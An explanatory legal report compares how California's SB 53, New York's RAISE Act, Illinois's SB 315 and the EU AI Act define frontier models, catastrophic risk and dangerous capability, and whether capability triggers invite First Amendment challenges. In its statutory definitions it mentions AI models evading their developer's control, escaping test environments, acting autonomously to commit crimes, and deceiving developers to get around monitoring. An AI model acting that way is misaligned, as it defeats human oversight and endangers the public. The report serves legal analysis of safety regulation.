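# How AI safety laws in California, New York and the EU define dangerous capability, and whether those definitions invite free speech challenges

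## What is a capability trigger, and when is a law content-based?

California, New York and the European Union (EU) have each passed a law that places safety duties on companies developing the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. According to *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026), California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires developers to publish safety frameworks and disclose how they assess and reduce risks, and New York's RAISE Act imposes similar requirements. The EU's AI Act is much broader, and only part of it covers powerful general-purpose models. All three laws address rare but very large harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. To decide which models are dangerous enough to regulate, the drafters used a mix of criteria: the computation used to develop a model, the size of the company, what the model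 can do, and how much damage it could cause.

In the United States, that choice of measure raises a constitutional problem. A language model's main output is text, and the First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". A developer could argue that a law triggered by what a model can state or explain regulates information, and could cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law on prescription data.

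The First Amendment limits the federal government and, through the Fourteenth Amendment, state and local governments. It does not bind private companies or the EU, so nobody can challenge the EU's AI Act under it. But an American law that copied the Act's wording would have to satisfy the First Amendment.

### Compute, capability and two kinds of trigger

Developers train a model by running data through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters. Training compute is the total number of additions and multiplications this takes. Legislators write it as a power of ten, such as 10^26, which is a one followed by 26 zeros. A common rule of thumb for language models is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training data therefore takes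 about 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, so ten thousand such chips running continuously at that speed would need about four months. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts and can calculate it without reading any of the model's output.

Capability is harder to define. Legislators use the word for what a model can do when someone uses it, such as writing software, finding a security flaw or guiding a novice through a laboratory procedure. To test for a capability, an evaluator gives the model tasks and judges the results against a standard, such as what an expert would have produced or what the same novice could have done with a search engine. Sometimes the evaluator is judging an action, as when a model breaks into a practice network, but often it is an explanation. A test of whether a model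 can help make a nerve agent is largely a test of what it can tell its user about nerve agents. Most of the free speech difficulty arises because tests like this judge what a model says.

An invented statute shows where these measures appear in a law. Section 1 reads: "This Act applies to developers of models above 10^26 operations." Section 2 reads: "A covered developer must assess whether the model can help a person build a weapon." Section 1 is a *coverage trigger*, the part of a law that decides which models or developers it applies to. Section 2 is a *duty trigger*, the part that decides what a covered developer must assess, report or prevent. A *capability trigger* is a trigger of either kind that depends on what a model can do. In this statute, only section 2 is a capability trigger.

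If a company trains an enormous model that is good at poetry but bad at chemistry, section 1 covers it, and the company must run the weapons assessment even though it will find nothing of concern. Section 1 doesn't cover a small model trained on toxicology papers with a hundredth of the compute, however well it answers questions about poisons. The drafters could close that gap by rewriting section 1 to cover "any model that can help a person build a weapon", but then the developer's legal status would depend on the model's answers from the start.

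### How courts recognize a content-based law

American courts are most suspicious of laws that single out speech for its content. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015). Gilbert, Arizona, required permits for outdoor signs but exempted 23 categories, each with its own limits. An "ideological" sign could measure 20 square feet and stay up indefinitely, while a sign directing people to a nonprofit group's event could measure only six square feet and go up no more than 12 hours beforehand. A small church without its own building put out 15 to 20 signs every Saturday to tell people where Sunday's service would be, and the town cited it twice. The Court held that a law is content-based if it applies to speech "because of the topic discussed or the idea or message expressed". A law that draws such distinctions in its text is content-based even if the government's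 motive is good, so it did not matter that the town had no hostility to the church. A law that defines speech by its "function or purpose" can also be content-based. So is a law with neutral wording if the government cannot justify it without referring to the content of the speech, or adopted it because it disagreed with the message. Gilbert lost because it defended its limits on the grounds of beauty and traffic safety while allowing larger signs of other kinds to proliferate.

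In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising of Austin, LLC* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a law is not content-based merely because officials must read the speech to apply it. Austin, Texas, banned new signs advertising things located elsewhere and refused to let a billboard company convert its existing ones to digital screens. A federal appeals court read *Reed* to make this rule content-based, because an official has to read a billboard to know whether it advertises something elsewhere. The Supreme Court called that reading "too extreme". It found Austin's rule "agnostic as to content", since the message mattered only for working out where the sign stood in relation to the thing it advertised. The Court compared the rule to limits on solicitation, which can be neutral if they apply whatever the cause, even though an official must hear a request for money to recognize it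 as one. The Court also kept part of *Reed*'s warning about function and purpose, that a legislature cannot replace an obvious subject-matter category with a functional proxy that achieves the same result.

Justice Clarence Thomas (2022), dissenting in *City of Austin* with two colleagues, thought the majority had replaced a clear rule with a malleable one. He imagined a Catholic bookstore whose sign would probably be lawful if it read "Buy More Books" but probably not if it read "Visit the Holy Land". He also listed broad categories that the Court had earlier treated as content-based, including "advice or assistance derived from scientific, technical or other specialized knowledge". That phrase comes from *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), a case about a ban on helping foreign terrorist groups, and it fairly describes what a dangerous-capability test looks for. Justice Stephen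 Breyer, in a concurrence that the legal website FindLaw reproduces, wanted to treat content discrimination as a rule of thumb instead, because so many ordinary laws depend on content, including those on securities disclosures, prescription drug labels and workplace safety warnings.

*City of Austin* helps the government by establishing that a capability clause is not content-based merely because an evaluator must read a model's answers. But Austin's rule sorted billboards by location, while a clause that names weapons refers to a subject. A state would reply that its clause sorts models by what they enable people to do, and a developer would answer that "enables" is the sort of functional proxy for subject matter that the Court warned about.

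### The tests that follow

Once a court has classified a law, it applies one of several tests. The tests below for commercial speech and compelled speech (speech that the government requires someone to make) largely follow Sokhansanj and Arnold. The test for content-neutral laws uses the U.S. Supreme Court's wording in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025).

| Level of review | Where courts use it | What the government must show |
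|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Content-based laws, including many that dictate what a speaker must say | The law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest |
| Intermediate scrutiny, *O'Brien* form | Content-neutral laws, and some laws on conduct that burden speech incidentally | The law advances an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary |
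| Intermediate scrutiny, *Central Hudson* form | Commercial speech, such as advertising, if it concerns lawful activity and does not mislead | The interest is substantial, the law directly advances it, and the law is not more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* review | Disclosures that the government requires in commercial speech | The disclosure is purely factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest, and neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome |

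Few laws survive strict scrutiny. In a 2025 case about age checks on pornography sites, excerpted on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), the Supreme Court called it "the most demanding test known to constitutional law" and said it requires a law to be the least restrictive means of reaching the government's goal. The Court counted one free speech case in which a law had triggered strict scrutiny and passed, *Humanitarian Law Project*. That is also the precedent that looks most like a weapons-capability clause.

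The first form of intermediate scrutiny takes its name from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest. Under the original test, the government must have the constitutional power to make the rule, the rule must further an important or substantial interest, that interest must be unrelated to suppressing free expression, and the incidental restriction on speech must be no greater than is essential to the interest. The table uses a later version that is somewhat easier for the government to meet, and *TikTok* shows how much that version allows. Congress had in effect ordered a platform with more than 170 million American users to leave Chinese ownership or close. The Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, found the law content-neutral because Congress was worried about China collecting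 users' data, and upheld it. It also acknowledged that it had never set out a clear framework for laws that regulate non-expressive activity but fall hardest on people engaged in speech. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises Congress, notes that the Court has sometimes judged laws that mainly regulate conduct by a standard close to rational basis review, the most lenient standard.

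*Central Hudson* (1980) was about an electric utility's advertising, and *Zauderer* (1985) was about a lawyer's. *Zauderer* review is much less strict than *Central Hudson* review, and courts uphold most disclosure laws they review under it. But Sokhansanj and Arnold report that judges disagree about which disclosures it covers, and that some would limit it to those that correct misleading advertising.

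Because the tests differ so much in difficulty, classification often decides the case. The trial court called Austin's sign code content-neutral and upheld it under intermediate scrutiny, but the appeals court called the same provisions content-based and struck them down under strict scrutiny. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, a trial court applied *Zauderer* and let stand a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderate certain kinds of content. In 2024, the appeals court decided that the reports were not commercial speech and blocked the same law under strict scrutiny.

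### Product or information?

All of these tests assume that the law burdens somebody's speech, which is not obvious when the law regulates AI. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, doubts that a model has constitutional rights any more than a vacuum cleaner does. But he thinks the company that makes a model may be speaking through it, and the people who read its answers may have a right to receive them. For the readers' right he relies on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which the Court accepted that American academics had a First Amendment interest in hearing a Belgian Marxist who had no such right himself, although the government won on other grounds. On this view, a law forbidding AI to discuss foreign policy would be content-based, as would the same law applied to a newspaper. Sunstein still considers it an open question whether the First Amendment protects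 people who want to read something from an AI.

A legislature's label does not determine whether a law regulates speech. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court considered Colorado's ban on licensed counselors practicing conversion therapy on minors. Colorado defended the ban as a regulation of professional conduct, but the counselor who sued only talked with her clients. Eight justices held that, as applied to her, the law regulated speech based on viewpoint. They left in place two exceptions, for factual and uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech and for laws on conduct that burden speech only incidentally.

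California or New York would want to fit its law within one of those exceptions, and section 2 of the invented statute illustrates how the argument might go. It requires the developer to find out what its model can do, much as a carmaker must find out how a car behaves in a crash, and it does not forbid the model to produce any sentence. But the assessor's evidence consists largely of the model's answers about weapons, and a developer that dislikes the result will probably train the model to stop giving those answers. This leaves open whether a rule based on what a model can do regulates a product or information.

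## What do the California and New York laws define?

California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act share almost all of their definitions. Both use training compute and revenue to decide which developers they cover, then require those developers to look for risks of very large harms. A model's capabilities become relevant at that second stage. Earlier drafts in both states gave capability a larger role, and New York's first version would also have barred companies from deploying some models.

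### Which developers SB 53 covers

California enacted SB 53 on September 29, 2025. *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies, contains the full text. The law defines a *foundation model* as an AI model that is trained on broad data, designed to produce general output, and adaptable to many different tasks. A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

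The count includes operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning (further training, usually on a smaller set of data), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material changes the developer makes. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, and releases it. If the company then uses another 3 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total comes to 1.1 × 10^26 and the updated model is a frontier model.

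A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, and who has used or intends to use that much computing power. The law can therefore cover a company before its model exists. The wording also seems to exclude a business that downloads someone else's frontier model and gives it a little extra training, because that business has not used 10^26 operations itself.

A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a small laboratory whose parent company has revenue above that threshold counts as large. A startup with enough funding to train a frontier model but few paying customers does not count as large.

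None of these tests depends on what the model can do. The legislature recognized this gap when it found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that California may then need another law. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple it is to determine who is covered, and whether outsiders can verify this. Compute and revenue tests do well on all three criteria, while a test of a model's abilities would do worse, particularly on the first. The legislature would have to enact any changes the department recommends.

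### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of the heavier duties in SB 53 depend on the term *catastrophic risk*. The term covers only foreseeable and material risks that a developer, by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property loss or damage. A series of separate frauds that caused more than $1 billion in losses in total would probably not qualify. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property loss, because the law excludes lost equity value.

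The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

- giving "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

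The weapons prong can apply to a model that only answers questions, such as one that tells a terrorist how to keep a nerve agent stable before an attack that seriously injures 60 people. The law doesn't define "expert-level", so each developer must decide which experts to compare its model with and on what tasks.

The second prong leaves out most hacking that a person directs. Suppose a criminal uses a model to find a security flaw and help write the attack, then chooses when to launch it. The prong doesn't seem to apply, even if the damage reaches $2 billion, because a human was supervising throughout. It does apply if an AI agent (a model that carries out a series of actions by itself) picks the target and breaks in with nobody overseeing it. The prong isn't limited to physical or technical acts, since it also covers extortion and theft by false pretense, which people commit largely with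 words, but the model must be acting on its own.

The third prong does not specify what the model must do once it is out of control. The thresholds for casualties and property damage still apply, so a model that escapes a test environment without causing harm has not caused a catastrophe as the law defines it, though the escape may be good evidence of a risk.

SB 53 then excludes certain risks from the definition, including the risk from information that a model outputs if people can already get it, in a "substantially similar form", from some public source that isn't itself a foundation model. This exclusion bears most directly on the free speech argument because it separates the information the law covers from the information it doesn't. For example, the risk from a toxicology textbook passage that a model repeats doesn't count, however dangerous the passage is. But the risk probably does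 count if the model works out why one user's batch of a chemical keeps failing, since no textbook contains that answer.

The law is harder to apply when a model combines steps from forty published papers into a single usable procedure. Only the individual steps were public, and the law doesn't define "substantially similar form". A developer also can't defend its model by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer, because a foundation model doesn't count as a public source.

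The remaining exclusions cover lawful activity of the federal government and harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 uses a separate term, *critical safety incident*, for events that have already happened. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the term covers:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), or their unauthorized modification or removal, if this results in death or bodily injury
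- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a frontier model, if this causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to produce such behavior

Under California law, a theft of model weights or a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it injures at least one person. A catastrophic risk, by contrast, has to threaten more than 50 people or $1 billion in property. If a foreign intelligence service copies a company's best model and the theft has not yet injured anyone, it is not a critical safety incident. Deception is the only kind of incident that a developer must report before any harm has occurred.

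### Which duties each definition switches on

Developers that pass 10^26 operations take on the lighter duties. A frontier developer of any size must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller company's report only has to give the company's website, a way to get in touch, the release date, the model's supported languages and output types, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

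The same developer must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The developer also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, unless it made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

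A frontier developer with revenue above $500 million counts as a large frontier developer and has heavier duties. It must write, publish and comply with a *frontier AI framework*, a document that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the security of unreleased model weights, the use of outside evaluators, and the risks of using a model inside the company. It must also cover how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for deciding whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", which is one of the ten. This is the only duty in SB 53 that refers to a model's capabilities.

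The developer chooses those thresholds. SB 53 doesn't prescribe a test or a passing score, and it doesn't forbid releasing a model that crosses a threshold. But it requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so a company that has promised to hold back any model above a certain threshold could face a penalty for releasing one.

A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results in its transparency reports. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law. In the documents it publishes, a developer may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

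Only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. These penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that never publishes a transparency report breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under the chapter.

SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The rules define catastrophic risk separately, using "foundation model" in place of "frontier model". An employee of a frontier developer can therefore report a serious danger from one of the company's smaller models, even though the company doesn't have to assess that model or publish anything about it.

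### How California moved away from capability

California's legislature first tried to regulate frontier models with SB 1047, a 2024 bill by Scott Wiener, the state senator who later wrote SB 53. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* describes an early version that covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. That version also covered any model that its developer could reasonably expect to have "similar performance capabilities", as measured by common benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions and tasks. The bill could therefore cover a model because of its capability, and would still have applied if a company had found a way to train an equally strong model with a tenth of the compute.

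Developers' duties under the bill also depended on capability. The bill let a developer make a "positive safety determination" if it could reasonably rule out that its model had a "hazardous capability" or might come close to having one, after allowing a margin for safety.

By June 2024, the drafters had replaced hazardous capabilities with *critical harm*. The version in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and models made by fine-tuning one of those with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from serious crimes that a model committed autonomously; and other grave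 harms of comparable severity. Before releasing a model, a developer would have had to assess whether it was "reasonably capable" of causing a critical harm. The bill would have barred the developer from releasing the model or using it commercially if there was an unreasonable risk that it could cause or enable one.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted regulation based on an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He convened a working group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025.

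Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was narrower from the start, but in July 2025 it still defined capability separately. According to the Assembly committee's first *SB 53* analysis (2025), dated July 16, the draft defined "dangerous capability" as a foundation model's capacity to do any of four things. It then defined catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from an incident, scheme or course of conduct "involving a dangerous capability". The committee's summary omits serious injuries.

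Coverage in that draft depended on compute alone. Any developer that had trained one model above 10^26 operations would have had to publish a safety protocol for its foundation models, including smaller ones. It could exclude models that posed no material catastrophic risk if it explained how it did so. From 2027 onward, the Attorney General could have redefined which developers were covered. The committee wanted to give capability a larger role, and proposed that developers publish their capability thresholds, disclose when a model exceeded one, and document their response. It also proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million and yearly outside audits starting in 2030.

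The final amendments, by contrast, mostly narrowed the bill. The committee's second *SB 53* analysis (2025), dated September 11, explains that the drafters did this to address opponents' concerns, and that they merged the definition of dangerous capabilities into the definition of catastrophic risk. The wording changed as follows.

| July 2025 draft: the model has the capacity to | Enacted law: the incident involves the model |
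|---|---|
| Provide expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Providing the same help |
| Conduct or assist in a cyberattack | Carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight |
| Commit extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony with limited human intervention | Committing murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight |
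| Evade the control of its developer or user | Evading that control |

The July draft described what a model can do, while the enacted law describes what it does in an incident, but the two differ less in practice than their wording suggests. A catastrophic risk concerns something that has not happened yet, so a developer can hardly assess it without finding out what its model can do. The framework clause on thresholds also still uses the word "capabilities".

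The change to the cyberattack clause matters more. The draft counted helping a human hacker as a dangerous capability, and the enacted definition does not. The drafters also deleted "scheme, or course of conduct", so a harm that builds up over many incidents no longer fits the definition easily. But they widened the definition by lowering the casualty threshold from more than 100 people to more than 50.

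The September amendments added the exclusion for publicly accessible information. They also raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, dropped the audits, removed the Attorney General's power to redefine coverage, and exempted foundation models below the compute threshold from the main duties. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited several kinds of critical safety incident to cases of actual harm. Under the July version, unauthorized access to a model's weights was reportable whether or not anyone was injured.

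### The RAISE Act as New York first signed it

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, on the condition that the legislature amend it to more closely match California's law, according to Wikipedia's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The text she signed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), differs from SB 53 in nearly every definition.

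That version defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. *Compute cost* meant the price of the final training run at average published US cloud prices when training began. A company that owned its chips would still have had to use those prices, and failed runs and early experiments did not count.

The act also covered some much cheaper models made by *knowledge distillation*. In this process, a developer trains a smaller model with the help of a larger one, often on the larger one's answers, so that it acquires much of the larger one's ability for far less money. A distilled model was a frontier model if its own compute cost more than $5 million. The definition of distillation applied only if the smaller model had "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the larger one, so somebody would have had to compare what the two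 could do, much as under the early SB 1047 clause on similar performance. No other part of New York's coverage test depended on capability.

The duties applied only to a *large developer*, defined as a person or company that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. A company that made only distilled models, spending $6 million on compute for each, would not have passed that total until its seventeenth model. Accredited colleges and universities were exempt for their academic research.

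The harm-based term was *critical harm*, which meant the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages, "caused or materially enabled by" a large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model. The harm had to result either from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it. The second category covered far more crimes than California's list of four, and it also covered soliciting or aiding such crimes.

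The act addressed human misuse through causation requirements. If another person inflicted the harm, the developer was responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable result of them, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, security measures or safety protocols. The act had no exclusion for publicly accessible information and no phrase like "expert-level assistance".

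Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to write and publish a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe in detail how the developer would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including whether anyone could increase that risk by misusing or modifying the model, combining it with other software, or using it to build another frontier model. Where reasonably possible, the developer had to record its tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. It also had to review the protocol every year to account for changes in its models' capabilities.

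New York's act had two rules that California's law lacks. A large developer had to put "appropriate safeguards" in place to prevent an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it could not deploy a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The ban resembles the one in SB 1047. The act did not define "unreasonable" or give a probability above which a risk would be too high. "Deploy" included the developer's own use of the model, except for purposes such as training, evaluation and complying with the law. A company therefore could not have avoided the ban by keeping a dangerous model for its own staff.

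The Attorney General could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, as well as an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it).

A *safety incident* was also broader than California's critical safety incident. Besides actual critical harm, it included the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, unauthorized use, and a model acting autonomously when no user had asked it to. These other events counted even if nobody was hurt, as long as they were demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident.

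### What the 2026 amendment changed

Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the promised amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), on January 8, 2026. Hochul signed it on March 27, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*, which cites the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. The codified statute, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027.

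The amendment repeals the first version and replaces it with a new article. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes much of the new text as taken from the California law, with several of New York's own provisions kept. The definitions of foundation model, frontier model, frontier developer, large frontier developer and critical safety incident now match SB 53. The amendment drops compute cost, knowledge distillation and the comparison of capabilities that came with distillation. It also replaces critical harm with *catastrophic risk*, using California's three prongs, its thresholds of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion, and its exclusions, including the one for publicly accessible information.

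The new article in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* also drops the deployment bar and the duty to put appropriate safeguards in place. The phrase "unreasonable risk" doesn't appear in it. "Deploy" now means making a model available to a third party, as in California. The article still covers internal use, but only by requiring large developers to assess and report its risks.

Under the one new prohibition that remains, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the program's running costs. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and the company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes or the model has a new owner. A developer that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The prohibition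 doesn't depend on how dangerous the model is, so a company that files and pays satisfies it whatever the model's tests have found.

The two states' laws still differ. New York requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so, while California allows 15 days from discovery. New York requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles the same ten subjects, while California requires it to describe how the developer approaches them. Both states cap the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, but New York raises the cap to $3 million for later ones. In both states, the main penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. New York's new article has no whistleblower section. It keeps the exemption for academic research at the state's accredited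 colleges and universities, and it applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

New York has also given its regulator more discretion. A new office within the Department of Financial Services can issue rules to implement the law, and it may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency, such as sending frontier AI frameworks directly to the office. The office can recommend changes to the definitions in its annual reports, which begin in 2028, but the article doesn't expressly let it change them by rule.

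### Illinois and the shared template

Illinois has since become the third state with such a law. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states as using "the same core regulatory template".

The enacted text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* supports that description. It uses the same coverage thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident match California's. Like New York, Illinois requires incident reports within 72 hours and makes large developers file a disclosure statement to operate, but Illinois requires them to renew it every year. The filing requirement begins on January 1, 2027, and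 the duty to publish a frontier AI framework begins a year later.

Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent third party every year to check whether it has complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency. The requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, if that is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, then reports on any material departures from the rules and on the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The audit requirement depends on the developer's size, regardless of what its model can do. The auditor must judge whether the developer followed the law and its own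 framework, but doesn't have to judge separately whether the model is dangerous.

None of the three state laws now uses a model's abilities to decide whether a developer is covered. The EU does, through its test of "high-impact capabilities". The table compares the current triggers for coverage with those in the versions that California and New York gave up.

| Law or bill | Coverage trigger | Duty trigger | Where capability comes in |
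|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, early 2024 version (never enacted) | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance on benchmarks | Hazardous capability | Coverage and duties |
| California SB 53 (2025) | More than 10^26 operations for basic duties; also more than $500 million in revenue for full duties | Release of a model; catastrophic risk (more than 50 people or more than $1 billion); critical safety incident (15 days to report) | Duties: thresholds that the developer sets for itself |
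| New York RAISE Act as signed in December 2025 (replaced) | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost, or a distilled model costing more than $5 million; developer's total spending above $100 million | Deployment of a model; critical harm (100 or more people or at least $1 billion), with a bar on deployment at unreasonable risk; safety incident (72 hours) | Coverage, for distilled models; duties, in the testing and yearly review of protocols |
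| New York RAISE Act as amended (from January 1, 2027) | Same as SB 53, for models with a link to New York | Same as SB 53, but 72 hours for incidents; large developers must file a disclosure statement to operate | Same as SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, but 72 hours for incidents; large developers must file a disclosure statement to operate and have a yearly audit from 2028 | Same as SB 53 |

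## How does the EU decide that a model has systemic risk?

The EU's AI Act reserves its heaviest duties on general-purpose models for those "with systemic risk", and a model enters that class mainly because of what it can do. Training compute matters only as evidence of ability. *AI Act* (2025), a short briefing from the European Parliament's research service, says that the Act regulates general-purpose models "according to their capabilities". Under the American laws, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations counts as a frontier model without any test of its abilities.

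The duties fall on the *provider*, roughly the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market, wherever that company is based. A provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and hacking. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces these rules through its AI Office. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

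### The definitions in Article 3

*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online copy of the Act, defines a *general-purpose AI model* as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many other products. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. An unusually versatile model qualifies even below that threshold, while a model trained only to transcribe speech doesn't qualify even if its training took 10^24 operations. The guidelines don't bind providers or the courts, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

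*High-impact capabilities* are capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The definition compares a model with its rivals, so the threshold rises whenever someone releases a better one. It doesn't specify a subject, such as weapons or hacking, or a minimum score. A model released in early 2025 could therefore meet the definition while an equally capable one released at the end of 2026 does not, although both could do the same damage. The Commission asks whether a model is "amongst the most advanced models", although the definition, read literally, might cover only the single best model, since nothing else would match it.

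A *systemic risk* must be specific to high-impact capabilities, be able to spread "at scale across the value chain" (through the many businesses that build on a model), and have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". Unlike the American definition of catastrophic risk, the EU definition sets no minimum for casualties or damage, and a harm that builds up gradually across millions of conversations could satisfy it.

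### The capability test and the compute presumption

Under Article 51(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, judged by suitable technical methods such as benchmarks. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, but the consolidated text of July 27 in the European Commission's *Article 51* marks no changes to the classification rule.

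Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. *Recital 111* in the Act's preamble justifies using compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" at the time the Act took effect. The recital adds that the threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improve, and that benchmarks should supplement it.

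Because compute is only evidence, a model's classification can differ from what the threshold of 10^25 operations suggests. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations can avoid the systemic-risk category if its provider proves that it performs poorly. One trained with 8 × 10^24 operations that performs as well as the leading models meets the test in Article 51(1)(a), and by the European Commission's reading, its provider has the full set of duties as soon as the model meets that test.

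In practice, compute matters more than this suggests. Under the guidelines, a provider must notify the Commission only when a model passes 10^25 operations or when a company modifies an existing high-impact model heavily enough. The provider of the efficient model in the last example has legal duties but doesn't have to notify the Commission, which must find the model some other way.

The Commission's method of counting compute also leaves a gap. Providers must count the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic data (training text that another model writes). If a company generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it must count the operations behind all 100. But it can leave out safety evaluations, failed experiments and the training of a "parent" model used in distillation. A company could use 10^26 operations to train a large model, distill it into a small one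 with 5 × 10^24 more, and sell only the small one in Europe. The presumption wouldn't apply to the small model, though the capability test might.

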